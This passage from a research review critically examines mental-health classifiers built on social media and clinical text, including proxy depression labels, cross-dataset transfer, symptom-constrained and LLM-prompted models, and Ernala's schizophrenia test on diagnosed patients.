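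Datasets from a single site can differ almost as much. In *Psychiatric Scale Guided Risky Post Screening for Early Detection of Depression*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out that three Reddit depression datasets differ in the forums they include, how far back the posts go and how researchers identified the depressed users.

Trifan and Oliveira (2021), in *Cross-evaluation of social mining for classification of depressed online personas*, measured the effect on two Reddit datasets. One was RSDD, the large 2017 dataset of self-reported depression diagnoses. The other was a smaller collection of 137 depressed users and 755 controls. The creators of both datasets had removed the posts that explicitly stated a diagnosis. Trifan and Oliveira trained three standard classifiers on word frequencies and report these F1 scores:

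| Classifier | Trained and tested on RSDD | Trained and tested on the smaller dataset | Trained on RSDD, tested on the smaller dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Passive aggressive | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.19 |

Trifan and Oliveira conclude that classifiers lose substantial performance in transfer. This is true if one compares the last column with RSDD, but the smaller dataset was also harder. After transfer, two of the three classifiers did about as well as, or better than, versions trained on the smaller dataset's own users. However, those versions were trained on only 486 people, so they are a weak baseline.

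Working out the error rates behind the F1 scores gives a clearer comparison. On RSDD, the support vector machine found 62% of the depressed users and falsely flagged about 1.7% of the controls. On the smaller dataset, it found 38% and falsely flagged about 8%. It did worse on both measures, even though the users came from the same website and had the same kind of label. F1 understates the drop because the smaller dataset has nearly twice the share of depressed users (15% against 8%), which tends to raise F1.

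The two datasets also differ in ways that have no obvious connection to depression. In RSDD's training data, the depressed users wrote more than three times as many words as the controls. In the smaller dataset, they wrote about a quarter fewer. A classifier that learned from RSDD that people who write a lot are depressed would be wrong on the smaller dataset. Self-related words such as "I" and "myself" made up a larger share of the depressed users' words in both datasets (about 3.5% against 2.8% in RSDD, and 4.5% against 2.0% in the smaller one). The classifiers stopped working even though this marker, which the optimists rely on, appeared in both.

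Another experiment by Trifan and Oliveira shows how much a classifier can depend on topic words. They collected 491 posts from forums on postpartum depression and 991 from a general forum for new parents, leaving out any parenting post that mentioned depression. A classifier they had trained on RSDD found 43% of the postpartum depression posts, but only 22% after they removed depression-related words from the text. Removing those words also hurt classifiers trained on the new posts, and the best one's sensitivity fell from 89% to 53%. The remaining signal could be anything that distinguishes a support forum from a parenting forum.

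Newer models still have this problem, although the most recent evidence is hard to interpret. In *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, Pall and Yadav (2026) trained BERT, RoBERTa and two related models to sort social media posts into depression, anxiety, stress and normal. AUC averaged about 0.98 on held-out posts from the same collection. It fell to 0.64–0.69 on Reddit comments and about 0.60 on tweets, excluding one model already trained on the Reddit data.

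However, the new datasets had labels for emotions, not mental health. Pall and Yadav counted sadness as depression, fear as anxiety and anger as stress. The texts were also much shorter, averaging 14 words on Reddit and 19 on Twitter, compared with 118 in the training collection. Neither a model that detected talk about illness nor one that detected depression perfectly would flag a football fan who is sad about a defeat. The drop is therefore weak evidence of how much performance is lost by changing platforms alone. It is better evidence that a label called "depression" can mean different things in different datasets.

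### Old diagnoses and the people who disclose them

A stated diagnosis can also go out of date. People recover, and an adult who mentions a diagnosis from early adolescence may have been well for years. *RSDD-Time* (2018) raises this problem and provides 598 diagnosis statements from RSDD, to which annotators added information about when the diagnosis took place. Most datasets lack this information and treat every post by a diagnosed user as a post by a depressed person.

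In *Then and Now*, Harrigian and Dredze (2022) examined what happens to such labels over nine years. They took the Twitter data from the CLPsych 2015 research competition, which included 477 users who had stated a depression diagnosis, and collected later tweets from the accounts they could trace. For each three-year period, one of the researchers read up to 30 tweets per person, selecting those that most increased a classifier's estimate of depression, and looked for evidence of depression based on the DSM-5 criteria. The two also trained and tested a separate classifier for each period.

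| Period | Users with a stated diagnosis who showed evidence of depression | AUC of the period's own classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2015 | 76% | 0.71 |
| 2015–2018 | 45% | 0.66 |
| 2018–2021 | 39% | 0.68 |

The percentages are rough because the reader was a doctoral student in computer science rather than a clinician, and other readers agreed only moderately about who showed evidence of depression. Thirty tweets can also leave out a lot. Still, the share of users with visible signs of depression fell by almost half, while the classifiers performed only slightly worse.

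That is odd if the classifiers were detecting depression. If they couldn't tell users without visible signs from controls, an AUC of 0.71 when 76% of the labels were right would imply an AUC of about 0.62 when 45% were right and 0.61 when 39% were. The actual figures were 0.66 and 0.68. Harrigian and Dredze raise the possibility that the classifiers may have used signs that weren't in the 30 tweets, but they are more concerned that the classifiers relied on something that distinguished the two groups from the start and didn't change when people recovered.

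The depressed group contained a surplus of fan accounts, devoted to celebrities such as Harry Styles and Demi Lovato, and the control group had an unusual number of daily horoscopes. The fan accounts have some connection to the topic, because fans discuss the mental health of young celebrities. Users in the depressed group also tended to write openly about sex, family conflict and drug use, perhaps because people who are comfortable announcing a psychiatric diagnosis on Twitter are also comfortable announcing other private things. Harrigian and Dredze suggest that this makes detecting depression close to sorting texts by topic.

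Harrigian and Dredze therefore distinguish between a classifier that estimates whether someone has a condition and one that estimates whether someone has a condition and discloses it online. A researcher who has only disclosure labels can build the second and mistake it for the first. The same problem affects the controls to a lesser degree. About 4% of the controls whose early tweets Harrigian and Dredze read showed strong evidence of depression but had never stated a diagnosis that the dataset's creators could find.

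The study also contains the best defence of self-reported labels. Three quarters of the users who stated a diagnosis showed evidence of depression around the time they stated it, and many of the signs persisted. That fits Coppersmith and colleagues' argument that few people would invent a diagnosis. But even when the labels are mostly right about the people who receive them, a classifier trained on them can learn to detect talk about illness instead of illness, because the labels leave out everybody who is ill and doesn't say so.

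Changes in what people talk about could also mislead a classifier used to track a whole population. *The Problem of Semantic Shift* (2022) cites a classifier that estimated that depression among Reddit users rose by more than 50% after the COVID-19 pandemic began, while other analyses of online text gave conflicting results. Some of the rise may have been real, but a classifier that responds to talk about illness and isolation would have shown a rise in spring 2020 even if nobody's mood had changed.

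### Newer models with the same kinds of label

Researchers still rely on these datasets, although the criticisms of them were published years ago. *Datasets for Depression Modeling in Social Media* (2025) covers 310 papers from 2019 to 2024 and lists CLPsych 2015, the source of the fan accounts, among the most used datasets. In papers from the past year, the models have changed much more than the labels.

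Alqahtani, Kayi and Diab (2025), in *StressRoBERTa*, continued training RoBERTa on 108 million words from Reddit users who reported diagnoses of depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder. They then fine-tuned it on 2,936 labelled tweets to find tweets in which people say they suffer from chronic stress. On test tweets from the same dataset, it reached an F1 of 0.82. They describe this as cross-platform transfer from Reddit to Twitter, but the ordinary RoBERTa, with the same fine-tuning and none of the Reddit material, reached 0.81. The result therefore offers almost no evidence that anything useful carried over from Reddit. The task was also to recognise disclosures of stress, so the model only had to detect talk about stress.

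*Depression subtype classification from social media posts* (AlSaad, Alshakhs and Thomas, 2026) takes its labels from the content of single tweets. It compared models on 14,983 tweets in six categories, including postpartum, psychotic and bipolar depression. Fine-tuned models reached an average F1 of up to 0.957, against 0.765 for the best large language models given only instructions and an example of each category. But without fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, still found about 99% of the tweets labelled as postpartum or psychotic depression. No psychiatrist could diagnose psychotic depression that reliably from one tweet, so the tweets probably name the condition or describe it in obvious terms. AlSaad and colleagues caution that the labels are not diagnoses and that the gain from fine-tuning may reflect word patterns specific to the dataset.

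An external test should reveal such patterns unless its labels share them. In *Neuro-semantic graph fusion for explainable depression risk trajectory mapping*, Karthiga, Joseph and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 232,074 Reddit posts. The dataset's creators had labelled each post "suicide" or "non-suicide" according to its forum and whether it openly expressed suicidal thoughts. Karthiga and colleagues renamed the two classes "at-risk" and "control" and presented the task as screening for depression risk, on the grounds that suicidal thoughts are one of the nine DSM-5 criteria for major depression. However, many depressed people have no suicidal thoughts.

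The team took some precautions that others neglect, such as never putting the same user's posts in both the training and test data. Their external test used 3,900 posts from a second dataset, drawn from r/depression, r/anxiety and r/mentalhealth and labelled by forum membership and self-reported conditions. F1 fell only from 0.914 to 0.882, which they call evidence of "genuine generalizability". But a model that had learned only to recognise posts written for a mental health forum could have done as well on this test. Their abstract acknowledges that both datasets come from Reddit and have community-based labels, and that the model still needs testing on other platforms and on people with a clinical diagnosis.

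## The case for adapting models with clinical data and symptom criteria

Some researchers accept that social media posts contain information about distress, and that a classifier free to use any difference between two groups of users will often use the wrong one. They want to add clinical information, such as a list of symptoms to look for or text from people under assessment, before anyone uses the model on patients. Some teams take a model trained on Reddit posts and fine-tune it on interviews, or add sentences about symptoms to its training data. Others restrict what the model can use, or do without public posts entirely.

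### Deciding through nine symptoms

In *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires*, Nguyen, Yates and colleagues (2022) built a classifier that had to detect depression through the nine symptoms of the PHQ-9, such as poor sleep, tiredness and loss of interest.

They first wrote a set of phrases for each symptom, such as "can't sleep", and searched for them in posts from 127 mental health forums on Reddit and in SMHD. A matching post became an example of the symptom unless it was cheerful, negated the phrase, described a hypothetical case or was about somebody else. For counterexamples, they used posts that mentioned sleep without matching a phrase, and altered some matching posts, for instance by changing "I" to "she". They then used these examples to train nine small classifiers on top of BERT, one per symptom.

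Next, they froze the nine classifiers, so that later training couldn't change what they detected, and applied them to every user's posts, giving each post nine symptom scores. A second model processed these scores in date order and learned from the users' labels which patterns of symptoms went with depression. In one version, the second model received more detailed output for each symptom instead of a single score. When the team tried adding up symptoms over two-week windows to mirror the PHQ-9, performance dropped because many windows contained too little data.

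The team compared this with an unconstrained BERT model that could use anything in the posts. They used three Reddit datasets. RSDD and a 2018 eRisk dataset rely on self-reported diagnoses. In the third, TRT, the depressed users came from r/depression and the controls from r/AskReddit. The table shows the results of training on one dataset and testing on another, using the more detailed version of the symptom model.

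| Trained on | Tested on | AUC, BERT | AUC, symptom model | F1, BERT | F1, symptom model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRT | eRisk | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| TRT | RSDD | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| RSDD | eRisk | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| RSDD | TRT | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| eRisk | RSDD | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| eRisk | TRT | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

The symptom model had a higher F1 than BERT in all six transfers, and five of the differences were statistically significant. BERT did better on held-out users from the training dataset, with an F1 of 0.71 on eRisk against the symptom model's 0.55. One would expect this pattern if part of BERT's advantage came from quirks of each dataset.

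The improvement is modest, though, with average AUC over the six transfers rising from 0.80 to 0.83. F1 improves most for models trained on TRT, whose two groups came from forums with very different topics. Part of that gain also comes from better classification thresholds. BERT had an F1 of 0.15 on eRisk despite an AUC of 0.84, which means it ranked users well but its threshold was poorly set.

Another variant gives better evidence that the restriction itself matters. Nguyen and colleagues added a tenth score that was learned in training instead of being tied to a symptom. On held-out eRisk users, this raised F1 from 0.54 to 0.73. But when they trained this variant on TRT and tested it on RSDD, AUC was only 0.59, compared with 0.78 for the version with nine scores. One unrestricted score per post was apparently enough for the model to learn what distinguishes r/depression from r/AskReddit.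 The harm was smaller or absent when the model was trained on the other two datasets.

All the test data came from Reddit and had proxy labels, so these results can't establish that the model works on patients. They also don't fully answer the objection that classifiers detect talk about illness, because people go to r/depression to describe their symptoms. The nine classifiers also depend on how people write in such forums. When the team removed mental health forums from the training data, average F1 fell by almost 0.23. Nguyen and colleagues expect their models to fail on other kinds of text, such as clinical notes.

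To use this method in a clinic, a team would need patients' own words with clinical labels, both to retrain the second model and to check the symptom classifiers. These classifiers performed unevenly even on Reddit, where F1 on 900 hand-labelled test examples ranged from 0.54 for loss of interest to 0.87 for eating problems. The errors included sentences such as "I completely lost my interest in him". However, a clinician can look up which posts led to a high score and reject a mistake like this, which is much harder with an ordinary BERT classifier.

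### Language models prompted with clinical criteria

Nguyen and colleagues also tried GPT-3, giving it four examples of each class, and it did worse than their symptom models in every comparison. That result is now out of date. A researcher can give a current language model a transcript and a list of symptoms and ask it to rate how strongly each symptom appears, without phrase lists or proxy labels. GPT-OSS's results on primary care visits show how much such models have improved.

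The answers still have to be converted into a severity score, and this step usually uses clinical data. *EmoTrack* (Wu, Li and He, 2026) compares its own method with two existing ones, LMIQ and AIDA. In LMIQ, a language model completes questionnaires based on the transcript, and a random forest converts the answers into a PHQ-8 score. In AIDA, a language model rates 23 features from 0 to 10, and a regression converts the ratings into a score. Eight of the features correspond to PHQ-8 symptoms, five are patterns of language, and ten are distorted ways of thinking.

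EmoTrack combines AIDA's ratings with the interviewee's own words. It works in three steps:

1. A language model reads what the interviewee said and produces the 23 ratings.
2. A second model turns each of the interviewee's first 80 turns in the conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. A small neural network estimates each of the eight PHQ-8 answers and adds them up. For each answer it learns which ratings and remarks to draw on, so that a remark about lying awake can count towards the sleep item.

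Wu and colleagues trained the network on 107 DAIC-WOZ interviews, used another 35 to choose its settings, and tested it on 47. They then applied it to E-DAIC without retraining it. The table gives the average error in points on the PHQ-8, which runs from 0 to 24.

| Method | DAIC-WOZ | E-DAIC, no retraining |
|---|---|---|
| EmoTrack | 2.47 | 3.70 |
| AIDA | 2.82 | 4.25 |
| LMIQ | 3.03 | 3.47 |
| Three methods without prompted ratings, in five versions | 4.09–4.83 | 4.90–5.36 |

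Methods that prompt a language model for clinical ratings clearly outperform those that learn only from the transcripts. Removing the 23 ratings from EmoTrack nearly doubled its error on DAIC-WOZ, while removing the interviewee's own words changed it only modestly. With so few labelled interviews, the language model's existing knowledge of depression seems to be more useful than anything a network can learn from the data.

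EmoTrack's lead over AIDA is less certain. EmoTrack was closer to the true score for 28 of the 47 people, and the 95% interval for the improvement runs from −0.16 to 0.82 points, so there may be no real difference.

EnsemBERT, one of the weaker methods, came from social media research, where its creators used it to predict answers to the Beck Depression Inventory. Wu and colleagues retrained it on the interviews. With the published settings, two of five training runs produced a model that predicted a score of zero for everyone. After extensive retuning, EnsemBERT's average error was still 4.11.

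The E-DAIC result is a weak test of transfer. USC ICT collected both datasets with the same on-screen interviewer and questionnaire, so this would not count as an external test under Muntean-Codrea and colleagues' definition. Even so, errors rose by about half for EmoTrack and AIDA, and by 15% for LMIQ. An error of 3.7 points also matters near the cut-off, because someone with a true score of 12 could easily get an estimate of 8 and screen negative.

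EmoTrack's estimates for individual symptoms are less trustworthy than its totals. On 35 interviews, it underestimated tiredness by an average of 0.46 points and sleep problems by 0.34, and overestimated restlessness or slowed movement by 0.46. These errors partly cancel out in the total, and the network was trained to predict only the total on this dataset. Wu and colleagues caution that nobody has validated the individual estimates as measures of symptoms.

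Other researchers apply prompted models to patient records. Ignashina, Bondaronek and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting Screening of Adolescent Depression With Large Language Models as Symptom Detectors*, look for depressive symptoms in settings with patients aged 15 to 17. Li, Zirikly and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Depression Severity With Clinical Global Impression–Severity Scale Scores From Clinical Notes*, estimate a standard rating of overall severity. These records come from the right population, but the clinician who wrote each note had already asked the questions and decided which answers mattered. A model that identifies every symptom in such notes could still miss the same symptoms in a patient's own account.

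### Text from people who agree to share it

Researchers can also ask people to share private text, which avoids relying on those who discuss their health in public. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Smartphones and Teen Depression* (2026) reports that large language models can analyse what teenagers type on their phones and predict the emergence of depressed moods within days. Isaac Treves, who led the study, is developing an app with his colleagues that would respond to such predictions by nudging teenagers towards more positive thoughts. Treves also contributed to *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* (Bloom, Treves and colleagues, 2026).

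This kind of data can include people who would never post about depression. Researchers can also measure mood at the time of writing, instead of comparing one day's questionnaire with a year of tweets. In *Adolescent Social Communication Through Smartphones*, an earlier study, 30 adolescents aged 11 to 15 contributed 22,152 messages over a month, or about 25 per person per day. Lower daily mood was associated with more self-focused language, as the theory of self-focused attention predicts.

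However, a model trained on daily mood could learn to predict days of low mood, which are not the same as depression. Researchers would still need diagnostic interviews to find out whether it detects illness.

Asking people how they feel is a simpler alternative to reading their messages. *Using natural language from a smartphone pregnancy app to identify maternal depression* (2023) predicted moderate to severe symptoms of depression over the following 30 days. A model that used the text people had entered, along with their demographic details and medical history, had an AUC of 0.72. Adding their answers to "How is your mood today?", on a five-point scale, raised it to 0.84. Anyone who has permission to analyse a teenager's messages can also ask how they feel, so the intrusion is justified only if the text improves predictions beyond what the answers provide, or works for people who stop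 answering.

Requiring consent also reintroduces a selection problem, since people who agree to share everything they type probably differ from those who refuse. This matters less for patients already in treatment, because the aim is to notice changes rather than find new cases. *Smartphone Sensors + ChatGPT Successfully Tracked & Predicted Symptoms in Adolescents with Anhedonia*, from the Brain & Behavior Research Foundation (BBRF), describes a pilot with such patients that combined phone movement data with ChatGPT's analysis of text so that doctors could adjust therapy while it was under way.

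### Training on text written by a language model

Clinical text is private and scarce, so some researchers generate synthetic text. In *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics*, De Duro, Franchino and Stella (2026) trained depression models without any text from patients or social media. They invented personas with randomly chosen ages, occupations, personality traits and levels of depression, anxiety or stress. A language model, Mistral Small, then played each persona, filled in a questionnaire and explained every answer in Italian. The team collected 2,500 sets of answers to the PHQ-9 and 2,500 to the DASS-21, which measures depression, anxiety and stress.

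Software reduced each set of explanations to 16 numbers. Eight measured emotions such as sadness and joy. The other eight described a network that connected words in the text by grammar or similar meaning. They included the number of connections and whether these centred on a few words. A random forest learned to predict the questionnaire score from these 16 numbers.

The team first applied the trained models to diaries that Mistral Small had written for personas with very low or very high scores. The PHQ-9 model distinguished the two groups with an AUC of about 0.95. They then tested the models on transcribed speech from 63 people with a clinical diagnosis of depression and 52 controls. The AUC was 0.695 for the PHQ-9 model and 0.780 for the DASS-21 depression model, with a margin of error of about 0.1.

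These results are encouraging because the models were trained without any text from real people and the labels were clinical. But the predicted scores were badly off. The PHQ-9 model gave patients a median score of 6.4 and controls 5.1. At the usual cut-off of 10, more than half of the patients would have screened negative. The DASS-21 model's scores were too high, with a median of 32 for patients on a scale that, according to the paper, ends at about 20. De Duro and colleagues therefore used the participants' diagnoses to choose new thresholds, testing each person with a threshold based on everyone else's data. This gave an accuracy of 62% for the PHQ-9 model and 68% for the DASS-21 model. The method therefore still needs patient data to set the threshold, even though it doesn't need any for training.

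It is also unclear what the models detected. Several of the network measures increase with the length of the text, as De Duro and colleagues acknowledge, so a difference in how much patients and controls talked could account for some of the result. When the team used Qwen-4B-Instruct instead of Mistral Small, the PHQ-9 model failed to transfer even to diaries. A classifier trained this way learns one language model's depiction of depressed people, which may leave out patients whose depression looks different.

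### Symptoms nobody mentions

A model that correctly identifies every symptom in a text can still miss a depressed person who doesn't mention any. In a diagnostic interview, the clinician asks about symptoms. The models above have only the text they receive, and if someone doesn't mention sleep, it may be because they sleep well, they were embarrassed, or the subject never came up.

Wu and colleagues also tested EmoTrack on counselling sessions written by language models, in which each client was assigned a set of symptoms and told to express them only indirectly. On one dataset of 369 clients with five sessions each, EmoTrack had the smallest average error of all the methods, yet it missed 71% of the sessions in which the client's true score was 10 or more. The other methods missed between 59% and 76%. When the team added a penalty for missed cases during training, EmoTrack missed 42%, but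 false alarms rose from 11% to 27% of the sessions below that cut-off. These results show that a model can have a small average error and still have very low sensitivity, but the percentages are a poor guide to any particular clinic because real patients may be more or less forthcoming than these invented clients.

Symptom lists can also omit things that people mention. *Capturing additional variance in impact of adolescent depression from free text* (2026) cites a review of 138 studies worldwide that found that only seven of the 15 most frequently mentioned features of depression are among the DSM criteria. A model restricted to those criteria would ignore the other eight, even if a patient talked mostly about them. Relaxing the restriction would let the model use them, but it could also reintroduce the differences between forums that Nguyen and colleagues had tried to exclude.

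## What happens when the classifiers are tested on diagnosed patients

The most direct test of proxy labels is to train a classifier on them and then apply it to posts by people whom clinicians have examined. Ernala and colleagues did this for schizophrenia in 2019. Their classifier, trained to identify followers of a support account, classified 89% of Twitter users correctly in cross-validation but only 21% of people in the clinical test group.

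### Four classifiers and the same 29 people

The team trained three classifiers, each on a group of Twitter users with a different proxy label and that group's own matched controls. The first group was the 861 followers, the second was 412 users who had stated a schizophrenia diagnosis in 2014, and the third was the 153 users whose statements psychiatrists had judged genuine.

To build a fourth classifier, the researchers recruited 88 patients aged 15 to 35 from psychiatric departments. Clinicians had examined all of them and diagnosed schizophrenia or a similar psychotic disorder. The researchers also recruited 55 healthy volunteers who had passed a screening for psychiatric disorders. The participants downloaded their own Facebook or Twitter archives and gave them to the researchers, who trained the fourth classifier on 68 patients and 46 volunteers, then tested all four classifiers on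 the remaining 20 patients and 9 volunteers.

| Label used in training | AUC in cross-validation | AUC on the 29 people | Patients flagged (of 20) | Volunteers flagged (of 9) | F1 on the 29 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the support account | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 | 0.15 |
| States a diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 | 7 | 0.61 |
| States a diagnosis that psychiatrists judged genuine | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 | 8 | 0.70 |
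| Clinical diagnosis | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 | 1 | 0.80 |

Of the four classifiers, the followers' classifier had the highest AUC in cross-validation but the lowest on patients, so choosing by cross-validation alone would have selected the one that did worst on patients. The patient-trained classifier ranked last in cross-validation and first on patients.

The followers' classifier had an AUC of 0.20, meaning it scored a random patient above a random volunteer only one time in five, which is much worse than guessing. Reversing its scores would have produced an AUC of 0.80, so the posts contained something that distinguished the two groups, but the classifier had learned to associate it with the wrong group. Nobody could have known to reverse the scores without clinical labels.

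The F1 scores make this failure look smaller than it is. The classifier trained on clinician-checked statements has an F1 of 0.70, only 0.10 below the patient-trained one, but its AUC is 0.31 lower. It flagged 23 of the 29 people, including 89% of the volunteers but only 75% of the patients. Flagging 23 people at random would give an F1 of about 0.74 on average, and flagging everyone would give 0.82, which is higher than even the patient-trained classifier's F1. Ernala and colleagues say that the clinician-checked labels had the strongest external validity of the three proxies, which is correct as a ranking, but the classifier trained on those labels was no better than guessing.

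### What the classifiers had learned

The weights of the followers' classifier help explain the reversal. The terms that counted most towards schizophrenia included "mental health", "help", "illness", "thanks", "suicide", "care", "work" and "stigma". People who work in mental health or campaign about it would be expected to use these words, and the followers of a support organisation probably include many such people, as well as relatives of patients. "I'm" counted against schizophrenia, contrary to the theory that ill people refer to themselves more. Swear words also counted against it, presumably because random Twitter users swear more than people who follow a charity.

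Ernala and colleagues read the timelines of some of the misclassified people. The followers' classifier flagged a healthy volunteer who had joked about being mentally ill for using a phone in day mode and had asked whether someone was bad for their mental health. It missed a patient who swore a lot. The classifier trained on clinician-checked statements flagged a volunteer who used words such as "creepy", "hell" and "help" when chatting casually and about pop culture. It missed a patient whose posts were mostly about travel and hobbies and showed no sign of schizophrenia.

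The amount of text may also have skewed the results of the followers' classifier. In its training data, the median follower had 320 posts and the median control 1,113. In the clinical data, the median patient had about 28,600 posts and the median volunteer about 21,200. If the team did not adjust phrase counts for length, the classifier may have learned to associate less text with illness and so tended to rank the patients below the volunteers.

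The classifier trained on clinician-checked statements had more in common with the patient-trained one. Both treated "I'm", "help" and "feeling" as signs of schizophrenia. But they differed on verbs, the present tense and words for the body. Words such as "die", "alone" and "sorry" were either missing from the patients' posts or did not predict illness there. Ernala and colleagues conclude that the proxy-trained classifiers had learned the language of people who open up about schizophrenia on Twitter and look for support. The patients in their study did not do this on social media. Owen says people who announce a schizophrenia diagnosis may be unusual, because psychotic symptoms can stop people from believing they are ill, and those who do believe it have reason to expect stigma.

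These errors are good evidence that the classifiers detect talk about illness. It is less clear what the patient-trained classifier learned. Its strongest signs of schizophrenia were the words "attack", "lifetime", "pray", "burning" and "angel". Some of these could reflect religious or persecutory delusions, but others are probably chance patterns, because the classifier had 550 possible features and only 114 people to learn from.

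### What else changed between training and testing

With so few people in the test, all the results are imprecise. A standard approximation gives these 95% intervals for the AUCs:

| Label used in training | AUC on the 29 people | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the support account | 0.20 | 0.01–0.39 |
| States a diagnosis | 0.38 | 0.15–0.61 |
| States a diagnosis that psychiatrists judged genuine | 0.51 | 0.28–0.74 |
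| Clinical diagnosis | 0.82 | 0.67–0.97 |

Only the followers' classifier clearly ranked people in reverse. The other two proxy-trained classifiers may have done no better than chance, and the clinician-checked one may even have been moderately useful. But the top of each interval is below that classifier's AUC in cross-validation, so all three probably did perform worse in this test.

It is harder to say how much of the loss came from the labels, because only the proxy-trained classifiers were tested on data from a different source. The patient-trained classifier's AUC of 0.82 measures internal validity, since its 20 test patients came from the same study as its 68 training patients. A fairer comparison would test it on patients from another hospital, where it would probably lose some accuracy too.

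The platform also changed, from only Twitter in the proxy training data to 99% Facebook posts in the clinical data. Moving a classifier between platforms can reduce its performance even when the labels are of the same kind. Most of the patients had private accounts and so were writing for people they knew, whereas the Twitter users in the proxy data wrote in public. The experiment can't separate the effects of platform, audience and diagnosis.

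Differences in platform may also have helped the patient-trained classifier. Facebook data came from 73 of the 88 patients, compared with 32 of the 55 volunteers. A program that classified every Facebook user as ill and everyone else as not ill would have an AUC of 0.62.

Ernala and colleagues knew that combining Facebook and Twitter text could cause problems, so they checked whether the language was similar enough. They used word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar ways, to calculate the cosine similarity between the text from the two platforms. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in exactly the same direction. The similarity was 0.98 for the patients and 0.84 for the volunteers, and the team concluded that the two sources were linguistically equivalent.

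The paper's own results cast doubt on this check. The team later compared the proxy groups with the patients and found a similarity of 0.907 for the followers, 0.980 for the users who stated a diagnosis and 0.982 for those whose statements psychiatrists had judged genuine. The tweets of people who stated a diagnosis were therefore about as similar to the patients' posts as the patients' own tweets were to their Facebook posts, yet the classifier trained on those tweets had an AUC of 0.38. The team also took 0.907 as a sign that the followers' language differed from the patients', but accepted 0.84 as showing that the volunteers' language was equivalent on the two platforms. The later comparisons used only the 500 most frequent phrases, so the figures may not be strictly comparable. More basically, any two large collections of everyday English share most of their common words. A classifier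 depends on differences between ill and well people within each collection, and an average over the whole collection can't show those differences.

The same data could have supported a better test. The training data for the proxy-trained classifiers included none of the patients or volunteers, so the team could have tested these classifiers on all 143 people instead of 29. They could also have run a separate test on the 15 patients and 23 volunteers who supplied Twitter archives, which would have kept the platform constant. If the AUC had still been close to 0.5, the labels or the choice of people would have been a more likely cause than the platform.

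### Facebook posts and medical records

If patients' posts contain a usable signal, a classifier trained on patients should find it. *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records* (Eichstaedt, Smith and colleagues, 2018) tested this for depression. Over 26 months, the researchers approached 11,224 patients in the emergency department of an American city hospital. 2,903 agreed to share their medical records and social media data, and 1,175 of them were able to log in to Facebook and share their posts. The records of 176 contained a diagnostic code for depression, and 114 of those people had written at least 500 words on Facebook before the code first appeared.

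For each of the 114 patients with depression, the researchers chose five patients with no record of it, and used only what those five had posted before the date of the depressed patient's recorded diagnosis. This design avoids two weaknesses of the Twitter datasets, because the controls came from the same waiting room as the cases and none of the posts could be a reaction to the recorded diagnosis.

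The researchers turned the posts of each of the final 683 patients into counts of words and two-word phrases, plus scores for 200 topics, which are groups of words that tend to occur together. A logistic regression on these features had an AUC of 0.69 in cross-validation, compared with 0.57 for age, sex and race. For the 307 patients who had posted in every period the researchers examined, posts from the last six months before the diagnosis gave an AUC of 0.72, while posts from three to nine months before gave 0.62. The AUC should rise like this if the classifier detects a developing illness, but only 56 of the 307 patients had depression, so the trend is tentative.

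Depressed patients used more first-person singular pronouns, as the theory of self-focused attention predicts, and more words for sadness and loneliness. But the topic most strongly associated with depression contained the words "hospital", "pain" and "surgery". Eichstaedt and colleagues point out that depressed people visit emergency departments more often. People who are often in hospital may also have more chances to receive a depression code, in which case the classifier may partly predict contact with doctors.

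The codes are an imperfect clinical label. A code can record a past depression that the patient mentioned, without any assessment of their current state, and patients with unnoticed depression would count as controls. The researchers claim that their classifier was about as accurate as screening questionnaires, but they base this on an earlier study that compared questionnaires with insurance codes in 1,551 older adults. The comparison shows that Facebook posts and questionnaires agree with such codes to a similar degree in two very different populations, but not that posts would be as accurate as a questionnaire if both were tested against diagnostic interviews.

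*Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts* (Merchant, Asch and colleagues, 2019) used the same recruitment project to predict 21 categories of illness in 999 patients, this time including posts from after the diagnosis. The AUC was 0.66 for anxiety, 0.64 for depression and 0.58 for psychoses, compared with 0.74 for diabetes and 0.79 for pregnancy. The patients in the two studies overlap, so the depression result is not an independent replication. Both studies tested their classifiers only on patients from the health system that supplied the training data.

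### Private messages before a first hospital stay

*Identifying signals associated with psychiatric illness utilizing language and images* (Birnbaum, Norel and colleagues, 2020) studied 79 people with schizophrenia or a related disorder, 74 with a mood disorder and 70 healthy volunteers. Most came from Northwell Health, a hospital group in New York whose psychiatrists had also worked on the 2019 test. The diagnoses came from medical records. The researchers analysed 3.4 million messages that participants had sent through Facebook Messenger, and photos they had posted. For the patients, they used only messages and photos from the 18 months before their first psychiatric hospitalisation.

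In cross-validation, a random forest distinguished the volunteers from the people with mood disorders with an AUC of 0.77, and from the schizophrenia group with an AUC of 0.76. It distinguished the two patient groups from each other with an AUC of 0.72. Both patient groups swore more than the volunteers, whereas swearing had counted as a sign of health in the followers' classifier.

Sex is a likely confounder in the schizophrenia results, however. Men made up 67% of the schizophrenia group, 27% of the mood disorder group and 29% of the volunteers. Guessing schizophrenia for every man and no women would give an AUC of 0.69 against the volunteers and 0.70 against the mood disorder group. The classifier's AUCs of 0.76 and 0.72 are not much better. Birnbaum and colleagues report that sex was not associated with linguistic differences within the schizophrenia group or among the volunteers, but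 with only 20 male volunteers they could easily have missed some. The comparison between mood disorders and volunteers doesn't have this problem, so its AUC of 0.77 is more convincing.

The schizophrenia classifier also did no better on messages sent closer to hospitalisation. When the team trained it on messages from the last three months before hospitalisation and tested it on other participants' messages from each three-month period, the AUC stayed between 0.65 and 0.71. The researchers suggest that some language differences may be lasting traits, or that illness begins to affect messages more than a year before a hospital stay. A stable difference in sex or background between the groups would produce the same pattern.

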